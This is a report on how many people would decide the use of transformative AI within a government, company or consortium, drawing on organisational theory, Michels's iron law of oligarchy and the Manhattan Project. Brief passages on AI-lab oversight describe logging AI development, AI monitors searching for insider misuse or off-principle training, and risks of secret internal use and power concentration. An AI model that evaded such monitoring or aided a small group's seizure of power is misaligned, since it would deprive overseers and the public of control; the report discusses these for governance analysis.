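# How few people would direct transformative AI inside a government, a company or a consortium

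## What does it mean to control an institution, and how can the controllers be counted?

Transformative AI is AI that could change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Proposals for who should control it usually name a government, an AI company, or a consortium of states or companies. Naming the institution leaves open how many people inside it would decide what to do with the AI.

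In a proposal from late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They think society should decide where those limits lie. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. In practice, particular people would have to decide on society's behalf, and nobody has yet said who they are or how many.

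The term transformative AI comes from the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists, unaided, to develop a technology that drives such a transition, by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at about the cost of human labour, or by driving the transition itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. A system good only at surveillance could therefore count if it were capable enough, which matters directly for who controls whom. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means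 by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the short definition on its own misunderstood it.

### The right to decide and the ability to decide

The *controlling institution* is the government, company or consortium that formally holds the most capable AI and decides how it is used. *Formal control* is the right, assigned by a law, charter or contract, to make decisions. *Effective control* is the ability to determine what happens, whether or not the rules grant that ability.

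*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can hold the right to decide while another effectively makes the decisions. A superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate can only recommend one. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, but both can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. When the superior knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best. When only the subordinate knows them, she approves whatever he proposes, because his favourite will probably do her some good and a blind choice could be a disaster. When neither knows, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. To use invented figures, if the superior informs herself in 10% of cases and the subordinate does so in 80%,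 he settles 72% of the decisions and she settles 10%, even though she has the full right to decide in every case. In the remaining 18%, no project is chosen.

This is a model, not a measurement of any firm, but Aghion and Tirole give familiar examples of the pattern: shareholders who have little control over their board, boards under the sway of top executives, executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals, and presidents who really control only a few of their governments' decisions. Counting controllers from an organisation chart will therefore often give the wrong number, which may be too high or too low.

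### Three counts in place of one

The number of people who control an institution depends on what counts as control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its procedure for models that could cause severe harm, the chief executive or a person he designates makes every final decision on deployment. If control means making the final decision, one person controls what OpenAI releases. The board can reverse that decision, and a committee of the board can review it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named four members of that committee, so including them brings the count to five, or more if the whole board is involved. Including the engineers needed to build and run a release makes the count much larger.

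This report distinguishes three roles. A *decider* is a person whose choice determines what the institution does on a given matter. A *veto holder* is a person or body that can stop a decision before anyone carries it out. An *implementer* is a person whose cooperation is needed to carry out a decision. Implementers belong in the count because, as *AI-enabled coups* observes, even dictators today need soldiers for their armies and civil servants for their governments.

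These working labels have no legal standing, and they overlap. For example, an engineer who is formally an implementer is also a veto holder in practice if they hold the only key to a computer system. A board of any size counts as one veto holder because its members block decisions together, although it matters how many of them must vote the same way. The number of deciders who must agree before the institution acts is calculated separately. Every count also has two versions, one based on formal authority and one on actual power.

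### The count belongs to a decision

In every institution, who controls AI depends on the decision. Training a model, releasing it, setting whom it obeys and using it against an adversary are separate decisions, and different people can stop each one.

The companies have begun to treat the first two separately. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a certain kind of training run on a frontier model. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group. If "may" means that this step is optional, somebody decides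 whether the advisers see a given case, and that person has a share of control that doesn't appear in any job title.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the clearest written rules on who decides whether to release a model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. On paper, that makes two deciders. The count changes, even with the same model and staff, if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous and one more adds little. The board and the trust must then both approve explicitly, which adds two veto holders.

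In May 2026, OpenAI still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 version is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI has arranged such decisions, but weaker evidence of how it arranges them now.

Deciding whom an AI obeys looks like editing a document. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make faithfulness to human intent the foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that this means the intent of users, developers and OpenAI itself. A few people could decide in an afternoon how to rank those three, and their decision would then affect everyone who uses the model. Outsiders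 can see the ranking if it is in a published document, but not if it is changed only in training. To catch such changes, Anthropic wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from its published principles.

An order to use a model against an adversary may never go through a release procedure, because nobody outside the institution needs to receive the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own models internally, warns that very fast progress inside a company might produce no warning signs visible to outsiders, so the company, or a smaller group within it, could use that progress for its own benefit. Anthropic's policy also addresses this danger, recommending that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should have controls that stop insiders,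 including the chief executive, from getting round the company's rules on use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

### An invented company

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, a nine-member board, and a chief executive who is not on the board. The charter lets her decide everything it does not reserve to others. A head of safety can block any release that fails the company's tests. Five board members, a majority, can reverse any decision.

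The company spends three months preparing a slightly better version of its public model. A release team of six settles the date, the price and the safeguards, and the chief executive reads two pages and signs. Formally she alone decides, but in effect the six do, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Her role is now limited to being able to stop the release, as the head of safety and the board also can. About 400 people do the work, and none of them is indispensable, so it is more useful to count how many would have to refuse before the release stopped. If 40 of them know how to run the servers and the company needs at least 25 of those, 16 would have to refuse.

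Suppose the chief executive learns that a foreign intelligence service has copied the company's most capable unreleased model. The four engineers with access to the model tell her it could break into the service's computers and destroy the copy, if they start within six hours. The company's lawyer tells her the plan is illegal, but she orders it anyway. The head of safety can't stop her, because that role has power only over releases. The board could reverse her order, but no director knows about it. Any two of the engineers can run the operation, so stopping it would take at least three refusals. Of the company's 5,000 people, only the chief executive, the lawyer and the four engineers know about the plan.

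| | Routine release, three months | Secret counter-attack, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders on paper | 1 | 1 |
| Deciders in effect | 6 | 1 |
| Veto holders on paper | 2 (head of safety, board) | 1 (board) |
| Veto holders in effect | 3 (those two and the chief executive) | 0 |
| Implementers | about 400 | 4 |
| Refusals needed to stop it | 16 | 3 |

The figures are made up, so they illustrate the counting method and are not evidence about real firms. They do help to separate the effects of secrecy and haste, which tend to occur together. In this example, secrecy limits the board more than haste does. If the chief executive kept the secret but took two weeks instead of six hours, the board still could not act, because it still would not know. With only six hours but no secrecy, five directors might manage to vote by telephone.

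Haste can also move effective control down an organisation, which the table does not show. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the conditions that do this, since a superior without time to investigate has to go along with whoever has the facts. If the chief executive is on an aeroplane that night, the engineer on duty may settle the matter. One person still decides, but it is no longer the person at the top. Evidence that few people decide therefore does not automatically support the stronger claim that the leaders decide.

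### Influence, and the power to remove

The lawyer in the example had influence but not control, being able to make an outcome more likely but not to settle or block it. A fair test of control is what happens when the person disagrees with the decider and neither gives way. By that test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacked control under the 2025 rules. It reviewed the evidence and recommended safeguards, but the company's leadership appointed its members for one-year terms and could decide without it. The rules specify that the group has no power to "filibuster". Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, which gives them the means to object but not a veto.

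Advising is harder to distinguish from deciding when a decider always follows her adviser. By the definition above, the adviser has effective control, but the decider can take it back whenever she informs herself and cares enough to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors may build a reputation for leaving small matters alone and stepping in on important ones. If that holds for AI, people at the top should take back control from release teams and advisers for the largest decisions, unless there is no time to step in.

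A headcount also doesn't show whether anyone can dismiss the people counted. In a democracy, a handful of ministers may make a decision, but voters keep some control over them because ministers who act against the voters' wishes can lose office. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes elections as a limit on what a government can do and stay in power. It adds that people in power can also restrict the public, for instance by curbing free speech, and that AI could help them do it. Removal is slow, and would not have stopped the counter-attack on Friday night except to the extent that fear of later dismissal deterred the chief executive. But it keeps one bad decision from becoming permanent, so abolishing the power of removal would be worse than almost any other decision a small group could make.

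### Two claims to test

The first claim is that in any institution, a dozen people or fewer always end up deciding how it uses transformative AI, and nobody else can stop them in time. The sociologist Robert Michels made a similar claim about every large organisation in 1911. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that in the extreme case, a single country, a single company or one person could end up with almost all power in the world. If the first claim is right, these three cases differ less than they seem to, because a company where one person effectively decides and nobody has an effective veto is already under one person's control for that decision. A weighty decision, preferably a secret or urgent one, would count against the claim if many people held a working veto over it, or if it failed because implementers refused to carry it out.

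The second claim takes the first as its premise. If a few people decide in every institution, the type of institution matters little, and the long argument over governments, companies and consortia would then be mostly about which of them is nominally in charge. Competition between institutions would not obviously help. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports Altman and Brockman's argument that competition keeps power from concentrating in one organisation. That may be true, but competition does not change how many people decide inside each organisation. If ten companies have one decider each, any of those ten people can act alone.

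The second claim does not follow from the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asserts that the effects of concentrated power depend on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, institutional constraints and how authority is distributed in practice. This assertion needs evidence, but it identifies the weak step in the inference. For example, two companies may each have a single decision-maker, but in one, five directors can dismiss her, while in the other, she appoints the directors.

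## Why did Michels think every organisation ends up run by a few, and was he right?

Robert Michels was a German-born sociologist and a disappointed socialist. He was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that a few leaders end up ruling every large organisation, even if its members can elect and dismiss them. He called this the *iron law of oligarchy* and summed it up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." If he was right, no charter could stop a few people from deciding how an institution uses AI.

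### From the crowd to the committee

Michels first argues that an organisation has to delegate once it grows large. A thousand members can meet regularly only with great difficulty, and ten thousand can't meet at all. Members also can't all rush to the scene each time one of them wrongs another.

At first the delegates have little freedom. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and written authority signed by every member to negotiate over wages. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that anyone could learn enough to take over the job. Some early English trade unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. This worked only while any member could do the job. As the job came to require public speaking and legal knowledge, unions began to examine candidates, and paid specialists replaced workmates who had done it in their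 spare time.

The specialists soon know far more than the party members, who get only summary reports. Socialist MPs learned about taxation and foreign policy, and how to word a question so that a hostile meeting voted their way. The party members end up like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Michels adds that the gap widens over time, because people learn the job mainly by doing it.

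Leaders also gain control of money, newspapers and jobs, and *Political Parties* has separate chapters on the party's finances and press. The party school in Berlin shows how money and jobs worked together. The party paid the teachers, and local branches supported the students' families. Of the 141 students Michels lists for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 got jobs in it as soon as they finished. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and he thought such people tended to resent the party afterwards. In some towns the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and ordinary members often failed to notice.

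Michels pictured a party as a pyramid, with its voters at the bottom. Enrolled members number between a tenth and a thirtieth of the voters, and fewer still come to meetings. The officials are above them, and "the half-dozen or so members of the executive committee" are at the top. Even members who notice that a few people run the party seldom resist. Most people, he thought, are glad that somebody else will do the work, and they come to feel they could not manage without their leader. A leader can exploit that feeling by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament gave up their seats because they had rejected a general strike that the party's rank and file supported. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

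By this stage the leaders treat their offices as their own property and start to guard them. When a youth movement arose outside the SPD's control, the party and union leaders first distrusted it and then took over its leadership. They set up a central committee with four seats each for the party executive, the unions and the young socialists, so the party and unions together could outvote the young socialists eight to four.

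Michels thought the main cause of oligarchy was that a large organisation can't function without people who know how to run it. This would still be true if leaders had no wish to entrench themselves and members were neither grateful nor passive. On this view, replacing bad leaders with good ones wouldn't help, and Michels thought that socialists who expected a new elite to be more faithful than the old one were deceiving themselves.

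### Why the German socialists were the hard case

The SPD was a strong test of Michels's theory because it was committed to equality and had democratic rules. Finding a few men in charge of a conservative party would have proved little, since conservatives had never promised to share power more widely. Michels argued that if oligarchy appeared even inside revolutionary parties, this was conclusive proof that the tendency exists in every organisation with definite aims. The political scientist Gabriel Almond later cited the book as an example of a "crucial case study", which tests a theory on the case least likely to fit it.

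But only the SPD's ideals made it a hard test of Michels' theory. In most other respects it was a party likely to end up run by a few, and much of the evidence for this comes from Michels himself. He wrote that it had a more solid structure than any other socialist party in the world. Its older leaders had exceptional prestige because they had led it while anti-socialist laws were in force. He also believed that Germans were unusually willing to take orders. That is a national stereotype, but anyone who accepts it has a reason not to generalise from Germany. The SPD was also enormous, and discipline helped it fight employers and the state. In 1966 the political scientist Dankwart Rustow called Michels' inference from this party to all others "brilliantly fallacious".

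### Three claims under one name

Michels's iron law combines the claims that leaders are few, that members can't hold them to account, and that leaders want different things from members. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, members may be able to dismiss a single leader easily, and a dictator nobody can remove may want what most people want.

May, a political scientist at Yale, made a similar distinction in *Democracy, Organization, Michels* (1965). He separated leaders' powers, such as their resources and security of tenure, from whether their policies depart from what their constituents prefer. He even suggested that Michels had given a favourable account of how organisation and democracy fit together. Michels's book gives this reading some support, and the law in it is less rigid than the slogan. Michels concedes that a party which can't do without autocratic leaders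 can at least change them, and that leaders must stay in touch with the members because a rival might win them over. He also thought that education would make people better at controlling their leaders, and he ended by calling democracy the least of evils.

A worse problem is that it is hard to say what would refute the slogan. C. W. Cassinelli made this complaint in 1953, in *The Law of Oligarchy*. He found the general thesis credible but thought Michels had stated it inadequately and supported it with inconclusive evidence. When members rebel and their leaders override them, Michels counts it as support for the law, but when the leaders give way, he says they are only pretending to submit. In 1905, coal miners in the Ruhr went on strike against their union leaders' wishes, which looks like a counterexample. Michels replied that the leaders had been threatening the employers with a strike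 for months, so the miners naturally assumed they had approval. He may have been right about the Ruhr, but with so many explanations available, almost no event could count against him.

Robert Dahl proposed a stricter test in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). He was writing about theories that a hidden elite governed American cities or the whole country, but the test works for any organisation. Someone who says that an elite rules must specify who belongs to it, find a fair sample of important decisions on which that group wanted something different from everyone else, and show that the group regularly got its way. Dahl also warned that people who could control a decision if they acted together may never do so, and that power over one kind of decision doesn't imply power over another.

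Michels' book doesn't pass this test. The Italian deputies are an identifiable group who disagreed with their party about the general strike and kept their seats. But that is one issue in one country, and the deputies won by appealing to the voters instead of the party's members, so it isn't clear that a minority defeated a majority.

Dahl's test can also miss an elite that exists. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people can keep a question from coming to a decision, leaving no open disagreement to study. This is a serious limitation for AI, since the members of an institution can't object to a use of AI they have never heard of.

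### The printers who kept voting their leaders out

The best-known exception to the iron law is the International Typographical Union, the printers' union of the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). In most unions of the time, one group ran everything and rarely lost an election. The printers had two parties that had competed for the union's offices for decades, and the members repeatedly voted incumbents out.

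Lipset, Trow and Coleman explained this by the unusual conditions of the printing trade. Printers earned good wages and had high status, so an official who lost an election gave up little by going back to the print shop and had less reason to cling to office. Many printers worked nights and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders didn't run. Members could learn to lead a group and become known there without the leaders' help. The union had also grown out of strong local branches that kept much of their independence, so the opposition always held some offices from which to campaign.

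These conditions disrupt Michels's process at several points. Members could learn political skills and get news through channels the leaders didn't control, and leaders who lost office gave up little. But Lipset, Trow and Coleman thought few organisations would ever have all these conditions together, and they were nearly as gloomy as Michels about the rest.

A small group of officers still ran the printers' union at any given time, so its history doesn't count against the claim that leaders are few. It is, however, strong evidence against the claim that they must be unaccountable.

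### Unions that changed course

Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman tested a different part of the law in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000). By the later twentieth century, many American unions mostly looked after their existing members and had largely stopped recruiting new ones, much as Michels would have predicted. Voss and Sherman compared local unions in northern California and found that some had returned to recruiting, often using disruptive protests. In those locals, a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some of the new people had been activists in other movements, and the national union had pushed for change.

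This case is good evidence that an organisation's aims can drift from its founding purpose and later return to it. It shows little about whether ordinary members can bring about that return, because some of the pressure came from the national union, where one small leadership pushed another to change direction.

### Oligarchy on 683 wikis

All this evidence comes from a few organisations chosen because they were interesting. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, instead tested the law on hundreds of wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit together. The wikis were hosted by the company Wikia, and most were about games, television programmes and other hobbies.

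Wikis are a good test of Michels's argument because the practical obstacles he began with hardly exist there. Thousands of people can discuss a rule over several weeks without meeting in a hall. The formal leaders are administrators, who can delete pages and block users. The software doesn't limit how many administrators a wiki can have, and adding one costs nothing.

Shaw and Hill started with 76,473 wikis and kept the one per cent with the most contributors. After they removed those with corrupted data, 683 were left. For every week from each wiki's founding until April 2010, they recorded who had contributed, who was an administrator and what the administrators did, and they then looked for changes as the number of contributors grew. Three patterns would support Michels:

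- The wiki becomes less likely to appoint a new administrator.
- Administrators do more of the editing on pages about rules and policy, for a given total amount of such editing.
- Administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors, for a given total number of edits by those contributors.

They found all three. When a wiki's contributors increased about 2.7-fold, its odds of appointing an administrator in a given week were 19% lower, after controlling for its age and activity. A wiki about Seattle kept gaining contributors until 2010 but appointed no administrators after late 2005.

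The restriction on new administrators is the most convincing of these findings. The other two effects were statistically clear but tiny, at fractions of an edit per week on a typical wiki, and Shaw and Hill admit that users might not experience them as a "stark shift into oligarchy". Undoing an edit also doesn't necessarily mean that administrators and other contributors want different things. To exclude vandalism, Shaw and Hill counted only edits by people whose earlier work had mostly survived, but an administrator may still have been removing a well-meant mistake.

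The result weakens one easy reply to Michels, that better communications would have let everybody take part. Everybody could take part in these wikis, and a small group that had been there from the beginning still held most of the formal authority. It is less clear how much this matters to people who can leave a hobby website whenever they like. The findings are also averages, and some of the wikis looked considerably more democratic than others. A 2009 case study of Wikipedia by Piotr Konieczny found little sign of the iron law.

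The evidence supports the claim that leaders are few much better than it supports the other two. None of these studies found a large organisation in which most members decided most things. But the printers held their leaders to account, and the Californian locals changed course after their aims had drifted. Darcy Leach reviewed almost a century of argument in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005) and found no consensus on whether the law holds or under what conditions.

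### What carries over to companies and armies

Michels described how power moves from members to leaders in voluntary organisations that set out to be democratic, such as political parties. Companies and armies concentrate power in their leaders from the start, roughly as he thought parties eventually do. A company's charter gives the chief executive her powers on the first day, and soldiers don't vote on their orders.

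If organisations that try to be equal end up with a few people in charge, organisations that don't try should too. But their leaders aren't necessarily less accountable, because hierarchies often have outside checks that a political party lacks, such as courts, auditors and legislatures that control budgets. A shareholder who owns a tenth of a company also has good reason to find out what its managers are doing, whereas one party member among a million has almost none.

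His argument applies best when people have a formal right to decide but must rely on others to do the work. Voters rely on ministers, member states on a consortium's staff, and shareholders on directors, who may in practice have been chosen by the executives they oversee. Secrecy widens the gap in knowledge between the two sides, and AI probably widens it further, since few directors or legislators could check a claim about what a new model can do.

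By the same reasoning, if power comes from being hard to replace, a few engineers who alone understand a system may have more of it than the chief executive. They also meet one of the conditions that helped the printers, because a leading AI researcher who loses an internal fight can usually find an equally good job elsewhere. An official in a secret government programme has fewer jobs to move to and fewer people she can tell about what went wrong.

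Michels gives no support for any particular number of deciders. His half-dozen describes a party's executive committee and isn't part of his law. Shaw and Hill point out that he never tried to quantify oligarchy. The wikis they studied had a median of 7 administrators, close to his half-dozen, but the largest number was 247. "Few" in his argument means few compared with the membership, so a few hundred people at the head of a party of a million would satisfy it. He was also describing who runs an organisation from year to year, and the group that takes one urgent decision may be quite different. To support a figure such as a dozen, somebody has to count the people who settled particular decisions, which is where Dahl thought the search for a ruling elite should have started.

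## How many people decided to build and use the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb is a good case for the kind of count Dahl wanted, because diaries and minutes often record who attended the meetings. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At each stage, between one and about fourteen people decided what would happen next, and they weren't the same people each time. It is hard to find a stage at which anyone decided whether to use the bomb. President Harry Truman's clearest decision was to stop using it, though he usually gets the credit or the blame for its use.

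### The decision to build

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the US government released in August 1945, traces the full programme to the judgement of one man, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office. In late 1941 Bush concluded that the chance of having a bomb in time for the war was good enough to justify an all-out effort, and that the existing committee of scientists was the wrong body to manage it. On 6 December his deputy, the chemist James Conant, announced the all-out effort and the reorganisation to the committee. Nobody had formally consulted its members about the reorganisation, though Smyth, who was one of them, had no doubt that most were in favour.

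The Top Policy Group, which President Franklin Roosevelt had chosen to oversee the work, ranked above Bush. Its members were Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, Conant and Bush himself. When the group met on 16 December, Marshall and Conant were absent. Bush described his plans, and Wallace and Stimson approved them.

The expensive commitment came six months later. Conant estimated in May 1942 that taking all five promising production methods to full scale would cost 500 million dollars. In June he and Bush sent a detailed plan to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. All three approved it, and Roosevelt then initialled it. Six men had therefore agreed to build the bomb, including the two who wrote the plan. Congress had no say, because the administration concealed what the money was for.

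Roosevelt kept the formal power to refuse, and Smyth reports that he followed the project with interest until he died. But only Bush and Conant could tell him whether a bomb was feasible, much like the well-informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. A Military Policy Committee took charge in September 1942, and Smyth counts five men in control from then on: Bush, Conant, a general, an admiral, and Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project day to day. One of Groves's duties was to arrange for the use of the bombs when the time came, so the plan already assumed they would be used.

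### Eleven men and a list of cities

Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory and a few fairly junior air force officers were the first people to discuss targets in any detail. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, traces how their technical work narrowed the choices of everyone above them. They were building a bomb whose blast would flatten light buildings, which were common in Japanese cities. By December 1944, the head of ordnance at Los Alamos thought the only question left was which Japanese city to destroy first.

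In April 1945 these discussions moved to a Target Committee. Malloy names eleven members, five from the air force side and six from the Manhattan Project. They included the mathematician John von Neumann and Paul Tibbets, who later flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima. At its first meeting the committee decided to look for large urban areas at least three miles across. In May it rejected attacking an isolated military target, partly because a badly aimed bomb would be wasted there. On 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. Most of the war factories in these cities were on the outskirts, so the committee recommended ignoring the factories and aiming for the city centres.

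Formally, the committee's eleven members only made recommendations. But several people with more authority later said they wanted to hit a military target, and none of them got the plan to bomb the middle of a city changed. The committee's choice of cities was easier to overturn.

### Stimson, Groves and Kyoto

Stimson and Marshall discussed targets on 29 May without knowing what the committee had recommended the day before. Marshall suggested first attacking something purely military, such as a large naval installation. If that didn't work, he said, the United States could name several manufacturing areas it would destroy and warn people to leave them. Stimson also worried about killing civilians, and he sent for Groves the next morning.

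Groves had planned to take the list directly to Marshall. When Stimson asked for it, Groves tried to put him off by saying he would rather discuss it with Marshall first. By Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin", and told him to send for the report. While Groves's staff fetched it from across the Potomac, Stimson called Marshall into the room.

Kyoto was the committee's preferred target. It was large and mostly undamaged, and the committee thought that people in an intellectual centre would better understand what had hit them, according to *The Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). Stimson, who had visited Kyoto in the 1920s, refused to have it bombed because it was Japan's former capital and a cultural centre, and because he cared how the world would regard the United States after the war. Groves reported that day that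 Stimson and Marshall had not approved the three targets, "particularly Kyoto". Malloy takes this wording as a sign that they objected to more than one city.

Groves kept pressing for Kyoto. On 21 July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam Conference, an aide cabled him that his military advisers still wanted the city on the list, and Stimson refused again. The historian Wellerstein, drawing on Stimson's diary in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), writes that Stimson took the matter to Truman on 24 July. Stimson argued that such a "wanton act" might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against Russia after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. The final list had Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and a late addition, Nagasaki. In an interview nearly twenty years later, Groves said that Kyoto ought to have a statue of Stimson, but he still regarded Stimson's actions as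 "interference".

Stimson therefore had a working veto, and he used it against Groves, who ran the project. He could do so only because he asked to see a report that Groves had not intended to show him. Stimson had opposed the deliberate killing of civilians in general, but his veto only moved the attack from one city to others.

### What the Interim Committee was for

The day after the argument over Kyoto, Stimson chaired a meeting of the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group he had set up in May with Truman's approval. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists eight members: Stimson, his assistant George Harrison, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Navy under-secretary Ralph Bard, William Clayton from the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. Four project scientists advised them as a Scientific Panel: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest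 Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Including Marshall and Groves, fourteen people had some part in the discussion.

They spent most of the morning on what should happen after the war. Over lunch they discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese without killing anyone. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the programme, they rejected the idea because the bomb might not go off, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or put American prisoners in the area, and a demonstration would lose the element of surprise. In the afternoon Conant suggested targeting a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, and the others generally agreed. The next day the committee formally recommended using the bomb on such a target as soon as possible and without warning, but left the final choice to the military.

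A dozen eminent people took part, but they probably did not decide whether to use the bomb. Groves later said that the purpose of the committee was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made such an important decision alone, and that people outside the military had made it. Groves had reasons to play down a body that might have restrained him, so his word alone doesn't establish why Stimson set it up. But the rest of the record mostly supports him. The committee's official task covered wartime controls, publicity and post-war policy, but not whether to use the bomb. Arthur Compton thought from the start that the bomb's use was a foregone conclusion.

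Groves also apparently let the Interim Committee misunderstand the plan and debate a version of the attack that the planners had already rejected. Three days before the committee met on 31 May, the Target Committee had agreed to disregard industrial areas and leave the aiming point open. Malloy found no sign that Groves corrected Stimson or Conant when they spoke of hitting a particular war plant. The air crews later chose their own aiming points, to do the most damage to the city as a whole.

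### The order of 25 July

General Thomas Handy, who was standing in for Marshall in Washington, issued the written order for the attacks to Carl Spaatz, the commander of the strategic air forces. It allowed Spaatz's forces to drop the first bomb on any of the four cities once the weather was clear enough after about 3 August. Stimson personally approved the order. So did Marshall, as Wellerstein told Thomas (2026) in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*. Britain had already consented, as a wartime agreement required.

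Truman never signed this or any other order to use the bomb on Japan. Malloy thinks Stimson almost certainly discussed the order with Truman beforehand, but Wellerstein has seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw it. He thinks Stimson and Marshall wouldn't necessarily have assumed that the president wanted or needed to see it.

The order also covered every bomb after the first. The air force could drop more of them on the listed cities as soon as the project staff had them ready, without asking permission again. Two or three people in Washington and Potsdam had therefore left the timing of the second attack to technicians and weather forecasters on the Pacific island of Tinian. On 9 August the bomber's first target was Kokura, but the crew couldn't see it clearly enough to aim, so they flew on and bombed Nagasaki. Although their formal role was only to carry out orders, the crew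 decided which of the two cities was bombed that day.

### Did Truman decide?

In the conventional account, Truman listened to his advisers and then made the hardest decision of his life. He gave this account himself in a speech to journalists in December 1945, saying that he and Stimson had weighed the matter, "but the President had to decide." Smyth wrote in his official history that Truman kept in constant touch with the project. David McCullough's popular biography *Truman* (1992) dates the final decision to the end of July, when Truman wrote on the back of a memo from Stimson to approve a release when ready, but not before 2 August. The memo was about releasing a press statement, as the history website Not Even Past points out. The conventional framing is still common. For example, Davies (2026) asks in *'Empire of Ashes' revisits the decision to use atomic bombs against Japan* what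 led to Truman's order to use the weapon.

Wellerstein thinks the first question should be what Truman knew, rather than how many people decided. He concludes that Truman knew surprisingly little. Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes and included a 23-page memorandum from Groves. Groves said that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like reading papers. The project was already running without Truman, and he was content to leave it to his subordinates.

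Wellerstein's boldest claim is that Truman didn't realise the target was a city full of civilians. On 25 July, the day after he and Stimson had talked about Kyoto, Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Many historians have read this as self-deception or as written for posterity, but Wellerstein thinks Truman believed it. He proposes, according to Ross (2026) in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, that Stimson was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated how different Hiroshima was from it. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, adds as evidence that Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement given to Truman named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

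Some evidence suggests that Truman knew the target was not an isolated base. On 6 June Stimson told him that he worried about the bombing of Japanese cities, partly because the air force might leave the new weapon without "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. If he did, he must have known that the bomb needed something large and undamaged to destroy. But in May Stimson had told him that the rules about sparing civilians should apply to new weapons as far as possible, and Truman may have remembered the remark he preferred.

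Wellerstein also argues that the second bomb surprised Truman. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave about 6 August as the date for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the next. It left out the untested uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, which would be ready at almost the same time as the first tested type. Someone reading quickly could easily have expected one attack and then a gap of over two weeks, though the telegram doesn't prove that Truman did.

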